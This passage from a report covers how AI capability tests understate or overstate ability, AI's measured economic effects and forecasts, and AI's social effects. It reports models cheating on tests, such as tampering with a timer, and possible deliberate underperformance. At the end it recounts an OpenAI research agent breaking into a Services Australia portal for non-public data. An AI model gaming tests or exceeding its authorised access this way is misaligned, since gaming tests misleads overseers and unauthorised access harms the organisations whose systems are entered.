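- They can use a better scaffold, which helps the model plan, keep notes and recover from mistakes.
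- They can let it make several attempts and choose the best one.
- They can give it a larger inference budget, usually a higher limit on tokens.
- They can train it further on similar problems.

If these changes bring the total to 45, the first test had an elicitation gap of at least 25 problems. Nobody can measure the full gap, because someone may later find a better method.

### How METR runs an evaluation

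Before testing a new model, METR runs it on development tasks to choose a scaffold, sometimes a commercial coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex, and to fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. METR keeps these tasks out of the test because adjusting the set-up until the model passed the test tasks would inflate its score.

The model then makes six independent attempts at each test task, about 1,000 attempts in all, within limits on tokens and time. In theory this takes a day, but the software often breaks and some tasks need repair, so an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

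After a test, METR checks whether the model ran out of tokens, which may make its score too low, or cheated, which makes its score too high. A model asked to speed up a program might tamper with the timer instead. METR uses language models, keyword searches and its own staff to find suspicious attempts, and several people then review them and correct the scores. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning caught many cases of cheating.

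The tasks can also be flawed. In its January 2026 update, METR removed 15 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, generally because their instructions were confusing, they were easy to cheat on, or their scoring had errors.

Testers who give a model only six attempts at a task can easily miss rare successes. A model that succeeds 10% of the time will fail all six attempts 53% of the time. Testers would need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

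In METR's own comparison, the choice of testing software made only a modest difference. GPT-4o's time horizon was 9.2 minutes with the old software and 6.0 minutes with the new. On the newer set of tasks, the two gave almost the same results for o3, 116 and 119 minutes. But both were general-purpose software from experienced evaluators, so the comparison does not show how much a better set-up or a much larger budget could improve a model's results.

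### Gains expressed as training compute

A better prompt may add ten points on one benchmark and a web browser may add five on another, which makes the two hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, solved this by asking how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. They called the answer the compute-equivalent gain:

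compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

C is the compute used to train the model. C′ is the compute that a model without the new method would need to match the first model's improved score.

In one case, about 200 times as much training compute raised a mathematics score from 52% to 72%. A better way of choosing among the model's answers added eight points. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, getting the same eight-point gain from training would take 200^(8/20), or about eight times as much compute.

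The table gives an example of each type of method they studied. The one-time cost is a share of the compute used for pretraining.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools: train the model to use a calculator, search engine and others | More than 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting: ask it to reason step by step | More than 9 | None | 10x |
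| Scaffolding: an agent that explores several solutions and reviews its mistakes | More than 10 | None | 80x |
| Choosing answers: a second model picks the best of 100 | More than 26 | 0.05% | 200x |
| Data: train the model on its own programming solutions after a computer has checked them | More than 22 | 0.04% | Unchanged |

Most of the gains in the study were above five, and some were above 20. Further training typically cost less than 1% of pretraining, and sometimes less than 0.01%. The compute to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. Far more people can afford to improve such a model than to build one, and rules that apply only to large training runs do not cover the people who improve it.

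Each figure is uncertain. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and their figure for step-by-step reasoning was much lower when they used data from other models. The gains also apply to particular tests, whereas more training compute helps with almost everything. A calculator, for example, helps with arithmetic. A gain can also look enormous because extra training compute hardly helps on that benchmark. One estimate, for cleaner mathematical training data combined with a majority vote over many answers, was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 1.2 million, which Davidson and colleagues thought implausible.

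They also expected the benefits to shrink when developers combined several methods. Forecasters also cannot simply add the figures to the scores of 2026 models, because reasoning models already work step by step and most agents already have tools.

### Larger token budgets

In March 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular published tests with unusually large token budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as typical tests allowed. Many earlier models had lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens had mostly added cost.

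About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. At the higher limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and at most $60. Running 71 tasks five times each at that average would cost about $3,550. A government institute can afford that for one model, but the total becomes substantial when many models need testing.

Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points, the same logarithmic pattern as in OpenAI's charts for o1.

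Testers can use the same number of tokens for one long attempt or many short ones, and the better choice depends on whether the model fails by chance or because it needs longer attempts. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The tokens for one long attempt would allow 25 short ones. If each short attempt had an independent 5% chance, at least one would succeed 72% of the time, so short attempts would be better. But if the model always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others, repeating short attempts would leave its success rate at 5%.

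AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that an agent uses thousands of tokens on work that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's work. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these matter most for measuring a long time horizon. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones, its 20-hour simulated attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

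When the AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the token limit for its shorter hacking tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million, the best models' 80% time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that they complete 80% of the time) rose from about two hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the collection takes a person 12 hours, AISI reported in May.

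Hacking may benefit more than most tasks from larger compute budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* tested six models on five other benchmarks with the same simple methods. The models could submit up to 999 answers, and they summarised their earlier work when they ran low on context space. The last two columns give the average gains in points.

| Benchmark | Usual token limit | New limit | Gain from the higher limit | Gain from repeated answers |
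|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The gains in software are small partly because the usual limits were already high. AISI found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems, so its gain is little more than one extra problem solved.

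HealthBench is the clearest exception, as raising the limit 625-fold added almost nothing. This is probably because a model can test a program by running it but can't check medical advice that way. An elicitation gap measured in hacking may therefore not exist in medicine.

### How the gap affects forecasts

A compute-equivalent gain can be turned into time. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the number of years of growth that match a gain of G is

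years = log G / log 4.5

Five times the compute is equivalent to about 1.1 years of scaling, and 20 times is equivalent to about 2.0 years. If testers leave out a method that improves a model as much as that extra compute would, a capability may be present one or two years before they detect it.

The delay is shorter if algorithms also improve. With the sixfold annual gain from earlier in the report, effective compute grows 27-fold a year, and the same two gains equal about six and 11 months of growth. These figures may be a little too short because the sixfold estimate comes from benchmark scores, which already reflect some improvements in later training and elicitation.

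A forecaster who relied on AISI's test with the lower limit would have dated the 14-hour horizon about a year too late. Going from a two-hour horizon to a 14-hour one takes 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months at AISI's estimate of one doubling every 4.7 months. The error could be smaller now, because the newest models have improved faster than that trend.

The token limit also changes how fast progress appears to be. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months at the lower limit, it doubles about every 2.9 months at the higher one. After another year at those rates, the sevenfold gap would grow to about 20-fold.

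New training methods can improve performance by more than testers could have with existing methods. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's capability index, with almost the same pretraining loss. Models without reasoning training had been improving by about six points a year, so the difference equals more than three and a half years of progress at that pace. Nobody could have got that performance out of GPT-4o with a better prompt, so a forecast that allows only for the methods available when it is made can still predict capabilities too late.

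A forecast of a dangerous capability should also state who would use the model. Someone willing to spend $10,000 on a target can make a thousand attempts at $10 each, or a few very long ones. A test with a small budget may show fairly accurately what a casual user could do but greatly understate what a government or criminal group could do.

### How tests overstate practical ability

Test scores can also make a model look more useful than it is in practice. One reason is that models may have seen the questions in training, which is partly why OpenAI said SWE-bench Verified had lost its value. If a model remembers the answers to a tenth of the questions and can solve 40% of the rest, it scores 46% instead of 40%.

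Test tasks are also tidier than real work, and METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole piece of work than when a program scored it. Code can pass every automatic check and still be too confusing for a colleague to maintain. This matters less to an intruder, who needs an attack to work only once, than to a company that relies on a model every day.

Some elicitation methods give a model help it would not have in use. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a model got credit if any of its answers was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points when the model was told after each one whether it was correct, but only 9.3 points when it was not told. A user with an unsolved question usually has nobody who can tell the model whether its answer is correct, though in hacking a model can often tell from the target whether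 an attack has worked. On HealthBench, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, so a patient who read only the last answer would benefit less than the score implies.

A single test can understate what a model can do in some ways and overstate it in others. On The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's token limit held Claude Mythos Preview back, while the lack of defenders made the attack easier. Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of attempts and would succeed in 60% with a larger token budget. If defenders would stop half of those successful attacks, the real success rate is 30%, which happens to match the test result. If they would stop nine out of ten, it is 6%. Evaluators need to measure both effects, because there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

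A model could also recognise a test or underperform on purpose, although METR judged strategic underperformance unlikely in GPT-5.

### Safety margins

Tests give only a lower bound on a model's ability, so Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers use a safety buffer, taking precautions at a lower level of capability than the one they consider dangerous. They cite the example of Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time and reached the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks.

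Under that rule, a model that succeeded 10% of the time on 10 of 20 tasks, and never on the others, would reach the threshold with an average success rate of only 5%. A threshold this low is more reasonable than it sounds, because an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success.

The rule works only if testers give the model enough tokens. In AISI's example, the model would fail a 10% standard with 2 million tokens and easily meet it with 50 million. Testers would also need many more than six attempts to tell a 10% success rate from zero.

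A developer can also set a margin in terms of the time horizon. If it considers a 14-hour hacking horizon dangerous but tests with only 2.5 million tokens, AISI's results suggest acting when the measured horizon reaches about two hours. If the gap between the measured horizon and the horizon with a larger budget grew to 20-fold, the developer would have to act at 42 minutes. A margin based on one generation of models may therefore be too small for the next, so testing with a larger budget is safer than relying on a fixed margin.

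Larger margins delay or restrict models that may be harmless. Davidson and colleagues think a developer could use a smaller margin if it monitors how customers use the model and can block dangerous uses. That does not work for open-weight models, because the developer cannot take back copies that people have downloaded. The margin for these models has to cover improvements that anyone might make later.

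Evaluators also have to decide when to stop adding tokens. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten attempts cost $100 and two succeed, each success costs $50. This figure should fall at first as a larger budget allows more successes, then rise when extra tokens only prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest point shows the budget at which a success costs least. A safety test may need to go beyond that budget, because an attacker determined to reach one target might accept a much higher price.

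### Whether elicitation gets easier

Abilities that older models already had are becoming easier to find in newer ones. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, newer models were more reliable on five of six benchmarks and needed fewer tokens on four. A tester needs 29 attempts to be fairly sure of seeing an ability with a 10% success rate, but only two if the rate is 80%. The tests used the same simple methods for every model, without tuning them for each benchmark.

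The hardest tasks a model can do are becoming more difficult to test. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens, so testing them under the same token limit underestimates their ability by more. It cites a test in which a recent model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software, which would have taken an engineer weeks. At the average price in AISI's hacking tests, one such attempt would cost about $200, and 29 would cost $5,800. Testers also cannot save money by assuming that a new model can do everything its predecessor could, because newer models do worse on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

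AISI is trying to predict the results of tests with large token budgets from tests with smaller ones. The steady gain from each doubling of the budget should help to predict average scores. But in the March tests, runs of up to 10 million tokens could not have shown which of the unsolved tasks would be solved at 50 million.

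## How far AI has changed output and jobs, and what forecasters expect

By late 2026, AI agents could complete about two in five real freelance projects to a professional standard, but economists had found no large effect on US output or employment. The gain from AI shrinks at each step from a single task to a whole economy because someone has to check the work, most of the working week is spent on other tasks, and many firms are still experimenting.

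### Tests based on paid work

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

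A client with such an agent would save less than 41% of the work, because somebody has to find out which projects it got right. Suppose a client tries the agent on every project, checks each result, and has a person redo the failures from the beginning. If p is the share of projects that succeed, and c is the time it takes to check a project as a share of the time it takes to do one, then

saving = p − c

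| Agent's success rate | Saving if checking takes 10% as long as the work | Saving if checking takes 30% as long |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | −7.5% | −27.5% |
| 21% | 11% | −9% |
| 41.3% | 31.3% | 11.3% |

On these assumptions, the best agent of October 2025 would have wasted the client's time, while Fable 5.2 saves some even when checking is slow. An agent's success rate can therefore rise for a long time without any economic effect, until its successful attempts save more time than checking takes. The formula slightly underestimates the time saved, because a person can often reuse part of a failed attempt.

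In software, the person who checks is often a maintainer, who decides which changes to merge into a project's main version. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) links to a March 2026 note which found that maintainers would not merge many of the AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench's automatic tests. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, grades each change on whether a maintainer would merge it. The best model in Anthropic's comparison, Fable 5.2, scored 49.1%, which means that a maintainer would turn down about half of its changes.

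A high average score can also hide unreliability. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, based on ones that some model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average fell to 86%.

Suppose two models both average 97% on a test. One always fails the same three questions in every hundred, while the other has a 3% chance of failing any question each time it is asked. If testers ask each question five times, the first model gets 97% of the questions right every time, but the second gets only 86% right every time. Users can learn what not to ask the first model, but they have to check every answer from the second, including the easy ones. In the formula above, c stands for the effort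 of this checking.

Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. Extra reasoning may therefore do little for work that depends on drawings, photographs or screens.

### Whether AI makes workers faster

In METR's 2025 trial, sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved about 20%.

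The result applies to the tools of early 2025 and to developers who already knew their code thoroughly. METR's follow-up suggests that newer models do speed developers up materially, but METR no longer considers this kind of trial reliable, for two reasons.

One problem with METR's trial was that developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and others left out tasks that they expected AI to speed up. If a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time on five and make no difference to the rest, AI would save 25% of the total time. If the developer keeps four of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the saving on the remaining six is only 8%. METR concludes that the true gain was probably larger than its raw data suggest.

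Many developers also now run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to interpret. Suppose three tasks would each take two hours without AI, and a developer starts an agent on each and finishes all three after three hours. Measured separately, each task took 50% longer, but the developer did six hours' work in three. METR is now looking at other methods, including automated analysis of what coding agents did.

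Workers' own estimates of the time AI saves are much higher. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, surveyed US adults and Anthropic's staff about tasks that suit AI. Among the adults who use AI at work, 26% said such a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of the staff. The 2025 trial is a good reason to discount these answers, since its participants were wrong even about whether AI had helped them.

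Even a real fourfold speed-up on tasks suited to AI can save only a modest amount of time overall. Someone who spends a fifth of the week on such tasks and finishes them in a quarter of the time saves 15% of the week.

### Adoption and productivity

Most large organisations use AI somewhere, but far fewer use it widely. The Kent Clark Center's *AI and Growth* cites a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey in which 88% of respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function, up from 78% a year earlier. Only about a third said their company had begun to scale up its use. A company counts towards the 88% if one department regularly uses a chatbot, so the figure can approach 100% without much change in how people work.

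The share of working hours in which people use AI is more informative. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) gives an estimate of 3.35% for generative AI in 2024. Todd's figure of 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025 suggests that use has risen quickly, although the two measures may not be quite the same.

Growth in US output and productivity had barely changed when Karger and colleagues took their baselines. Output grew by an average of 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025, and total factor productivity by about 1%. Brookings cites a survey of executives in which about 90% of firms reported no effect from AI so far.

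AI could be having a moderate effect on productivity growth that no one can yet detect. Suppose growth normally varies by about one percentage point from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI. Averaging over n years reduces this noise to 1/√n points, and an effect becomes fairly clear when it is twice the noise. A one-point increase in annual growth would then take about four years to detect, and a 0.3-point increase would take about 44.

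Lichtenberg (2026), in *'We are driving in the fog'*, reports that hundreds of economists admit they lack a clear view of AI's effects. Data on particular firms, occupations and age groups can show an effect sooner than national totals.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most discussed sign of an effect on jobs is in the Stanford paper *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% in relative terms since generative AI came into wide use. They found little effect on older workers or in less exposed occupations.

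A relative decline in employment is larger than the actual decline when employment in the comparison group is growing. If employment of young workers in exposed jobs falls from 100 to 92 while employment in the comparison group rises from 100 to 106, the relative decline is 13%, but the young workers' employment has fallen by only 8%.

AI is a plausible cause, because beginners often do the routine work that models do best. Wages in the exposed jobs rose while employment fell. Karger and colleagues consider this consistent with firms employing fewer but more experienced people.

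Other evidence makes this explanation less certain. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether firms had adopted AI. If AI were replacing these workers, the decline should have been largest at the firms that had adopted it. Gimbel and colleagues (2025) found that the share of US workers in occupations at each level of AI exposure had hardly changed. Davis (2026) found that employment in the most exposed sectors had grown more slowly than elsewhere since late 2022, but wages there had not fallen.

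In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), Frank and colleagues used US unemployment insurance records to show that unemployment risk in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Something other than ChatGPT must have started the decline. Interest rates were rising and technology companies were ending a long hiring boom, and both would hurt the same occupations.

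AI could still have contributed to the decline after it began. If hiring of young programmers stays weak as interest rates fall and technology companies recover, AI would become the more likely explanation. For now, the Stanford result is good evidence that young workers in these occupations are doing badly, but weaker evidence of the cause.

### What economists and others expect by 2030

From October 2025 to February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed five groups about what AI would do to the US economy. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 staff at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the general public. The survey took about eight hours to complete.

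Participants first gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI would be able to do in 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robots can wash dishes as fast as people.
- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and can reduce years of research to months or days.

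An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. The scenarios described what AI could do, but Karger and colleagues told participants that regulation or habits might delay its use.

The economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Participants then forecast growth, both overall and under each scenario. The table shows each group's median growth forecasts, with AI company staff and policy researchers combined as "AI experts".

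| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Annual growth, 2025–2029 | The same, if progress is rapid | Annual growth, 2045–2049 | The same, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 62% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 59% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

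All the groups expected AI to advance substantially and the economy to grow at close to its recent rate. Their growth forecasts were slightly higher than most official and private ones, which are nearer to 2%. No group's median forecast was close to the growth of 15% or more that is possible in some models of highly capable AI.

The economists' most common explanation was that technologies spread slowly and unevenly. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population, falling immigration, and shortages of energy and chips. Their forecast of how much people will use AI leads to a similar result. They expected people to use generative AI in 10.1% of working hours by 2030, or 24.2% if progress is rapid. If AI raises output by 30% in the hours people use it, going from 3.35% to 10.1% adds about a third of a percentage point to annual growth, and going to 24.2% adds about one point. The 0.7-point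 difference is close to the 0.8-point gap between the economists' two growth forecasts for 2030.

The economists' low growth forecast for the rapid scenario therefore depends heavily on expecting people to work without AI for three-quarters of their hours, even when it is better than they are at most tasks. By Todd's figure, use may already have risen a third of the way to 10.1% by the end of 2025. If it keeps rising at that pace, the economists' main adoption forecast will be too low.

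The main measure for jobs was the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who are working or looking for work. It was 62.6% in January 2025. The median economist expected it to be 61.0% in 2030 and 58.3% in 2050, or 59.1% and 55.0% if AI progress is rapid. Ageing explains part of the fall, so Karger and colleagues estimated AI's part by comparing the rapid scenario with the slow one, in which the rate would be 59.2% in 2050. The 4.2-point gap is about 11 million of the roughly 270 million people aged 16 and over, which they rounded to 10 million.

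The unemployment rate would hardly reflect this, because people who give up looking for work no longer count as unemployed. The economists expected a rate of 5% in 2030, or 6% if progress is rapid. For 20- to 24-year-olds, they expected 9.5%, or 11% if progress is rapid.

In the rapid scenario, the economists expected blue-collar jobs to fall from about 13% of the labour force to 8% by 2050, while white-collar jobs stayed at about a fifth. Korinek and colleagues' model instead assumes that only office, professional, management and sales jobs are exposed before 2030. The difference is partly because the survey's rapid scenario includes capable robots. But the economists' forecasts of which occupations would grow by 2030 were also unrelated to a standard measure of how exposed each occupation is to language models.

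The median forecasts are very uncertain. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, economists' 80% ranges for the rapid scenario around 2050 were 1% to 7% for annual growth and 45.5% to 61% for labor force participation. At the lower end of the participation range, tens of millions of people would have left the workforce.

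The survey has weaknesses. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts and ended up with 121. Only two of the economists came from the group the researchers had chosen for being well known. The survey also showed historical data next to the questions, which may have pulled forecasts towards the past.

Fable 5.2's results on freelance projects and code changes suggest that AI already nearly meets the slow scenario's standard for software, four years early. In February 2026, a separate panel gave rapid progress a higher probability but made nearly the same economic forecasts.

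Economists and the public made similar forecasts but wanted different policies. Nearly 72% of economists supported paying for displaced workers to retrain, while 14% supported guaranteeing a job to anyone who wants one, compared with 57% of the public. The economists predicted that retraining would raise labor force participation by only one percentage point in 2030 in the rapid scenario.

### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about its effects

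Two forecasters can predict different economic growth because they expect different AI capabilities, or because they expect the same capabilities to have different effects. Researchers can tell which by asking forecasters how likely each AI scenario is and how much growth they expect in it.

Suppose Ana and Ben both expect growth of 4% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is not. Ana gives rapid progress a 10% chance and Ben gives it 50%, so their overall forecasts are 2.2% and 3.0%. They disagree only about how likely rapid progress is. Now suppose both give rapid progress a 20% chance and still expect 2% growth without it, but Ana expects 3% growth with it and Ben expects 7%. Their overall forecasts are again 2.2% and 3.0%, but this time they disagree only about how much rapid progress would raise growth.

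Karger and colleagues applied this idea to the economists' growth forecasts for 2030. They left out forecasts that did not yield consistent probabilities, which made up 11% to 21% of the total, depending on the question and date. They then divided the total variance, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, into four parts:

| Source of the spread | Share of total variance |
|---|---|
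| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Most of the spread in the forecasts is uncertainty that every economist shares. About 98% of their disagreement is over economic growth within a given scenario. In 2025, the economist Tom Cunningham had concluded the opposite, that disagreement about AI's economic impact is mainly about how fast AI will improve.

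Disagreement about AI accounts for only a small share of the differences between the economists' growth forecasts, partly because they believe rapid progress would make little difference to growth. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress raises growth by only about one percentage point, moving from 6.7% to 20% changes the overall forecast by 0.13 points. If it raised growth to 15%, the same move would change the forecast by 1.7 points, and disagreement about AI would matter far more. The finding covers economists who expect moderate effects, so it does not show why they disagree with people who expect explosive growth.

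Some of the disagreement within scenarios has little to do with AI. Even in the slow scenario, the middle half of the economists' growth forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 2.2%, which could reflect different views about trade or immigration. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that two people who both assume "rapid" progress may picture different AI systems, so a disagreement about AI would look like one about economics. They think this had a limited effect, because participants interpreted the scenarios in broadly similar ways in their written explanations.

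Sacher and colleagues found a pattern closer to Cunningham's. Among Anthropic's staff, 91% thought AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. But in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

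The two results are compatible because Karger and colleagues explain why economists differ among themselves, while Sacher and colleagues compare AI company staff with everyone else. Forecasters can also agree on how automation and unemployment are linked and still disagree widely about growth.

### Why technologists and economists remain apart

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Added to normal growth of 2% a year, the lowest forecast would make the economy 1.23 times as large after ten years, and the highest would make it 16 times as large.

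Asterisk's August 2026 account, mentioned earlier, attributes the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to their starting assumptions. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, names one of them, the economists' belief that weak links hold back growth. Coey cites Jones and Tonetti's projection that output will rise only 4% by 2040 and that a growth explosion may become detectable some time after 2100. AI researchers and company leaders expect a large effect within decades or even years.

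More evidence about AI's abilities may not lead technologists and economists to agree. A technologist who sees AI complete 41% of freelance projects will probably expect it to overcome the remaining obstacles too. An economist can accept the same result and ask which part of the work still takes a person's time. To settle the disagreement, they would have to agree in advance on what each expects to see in firms and jobs, and most of the dates they give are too far away to settle it soon.

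Later surveys show that many people expect AI to be enormously important but slow to change daily life. *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (Pethokoukis, 2026) describes a spring 2026 survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute polled economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public. About 80% of each group expected life at the end of 2030 to be much the same as in 2026. As *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out, the question was about how the world would look, not how fast the economy would grow. Someone who expects 4% growth could reasonably give the same answer as the 80%, because an economy growing at that rate looks much the same from one year to the next.

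In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts, on average, gave a 35% probability to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, for a total probability of 70% that AI would matter at least as much as electricity. Among members who had answered the same question nine months earlier, superforecasters had raised their average rating by 0.39 levels and experts by 0.20.

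The panel expected general intelligence much later than the AI Futures Project does. For the panel, general intelligence meant a commercially available AI system that does at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional in the top 10%, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and expected that agreement in 2050 if it came before 2100. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

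The panel's record is a reason to expect AI abilities to arrive earlier than it predicts. Its members predicted an 80% time horizon of three to four hours by the end of 2026, and METR published a result in that range before the survey closed.

### Figures that separate the three views

If capability trends hold and social effects follow late, scores on real work should have risen quickly by now while national figures stayed flat, as has happened. If society absorbs AI slowly regardless of what it can do, national figures should also have stayed flat. If AI research is speeding itself up, the change should have appeared first inside AI companies, where METR found it. We would therefore expect no effect on US output in 2026 under all three views, so the lack of one doesn't favor any of them.

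More specific figures do better:

| Figure | What has happened | Which view it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance projects that the best agent completes | Up from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months | Continued or accelerating progress, though slow absorption could still follow |
| Share of work done with AI | Low, but above what most forecasters expected for 2025 | Against the slowest forecasts of adoption |
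| Companies scaling up AI | About a third | Slow absorption, but the figure is from 2025 |
| Employment of young workers in exposed jobs | Down, but the weakness began before ChatGPT | None clearly |

The share of work done with AI may be the earliest indicator of which view is right. In Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios, that share starts at 1.4% in mid-2026 and reaches 4%, 12% or 30% by 2030. If it grew at a constant rate in each scenario, it would be about 1.9%, 2.6% or 3.4% in mid-2027. Telling the scenarios apart by then would require measuring the share to within about a third of a percentage point, using the same definition each time.

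Job figures for cognitive workers should also change before national ones. In the extreme scenario, Korinek and colleagues expect nearly one in five cognitive workers to be unemployed by 2030, compared with about one in eight of all workers. In the scenario that matches the median answers of US adults, cognitive employment falls by only 4%, and statisticians could easily mistake that for an ordinary downturn in a few industries.

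A recession caused by a collapse in AI spending, the most likely kind according to the survey Econbrowser describes, would make all of this harder to interpret. Unemployment would rise because companies had invested too much in AI, but someone looking only at the job figures could mistake the rise for proof that AI was replacing workers.

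## Social effects that do not wait for wide use

Some of AI's effects do not depend on wide use by firms. A single agent can break into a computer system. Students choose degrees and companies order chips based on what they expect AI to do later. People can also use a chatbot at home without waiting for their employer to reorganise.

### Harm from a single system

Early on June 19, 2026, an internal AI agent at OpenAI was doing assigned research on medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to another, Services Australia, which is responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

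The direct harm was small. The agent retrieved non-public statistics and read some internal files. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, or deleted any data. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as calling the impact "relatively minor".

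The political effect was larger. The breach was the first known case of an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to the Australian government's systems, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The government closed the portal, moved the data and began an inquiry into whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. The breach also strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law, which it plans to introduce in 2027.

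OpenAI took 83 days to tell anyone in Australia about the breach. The company had recorded it internally by August 12, after a review of old agent runs. On September 10, it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for public tip-offs, and staff there saw the message about 36 hours later.

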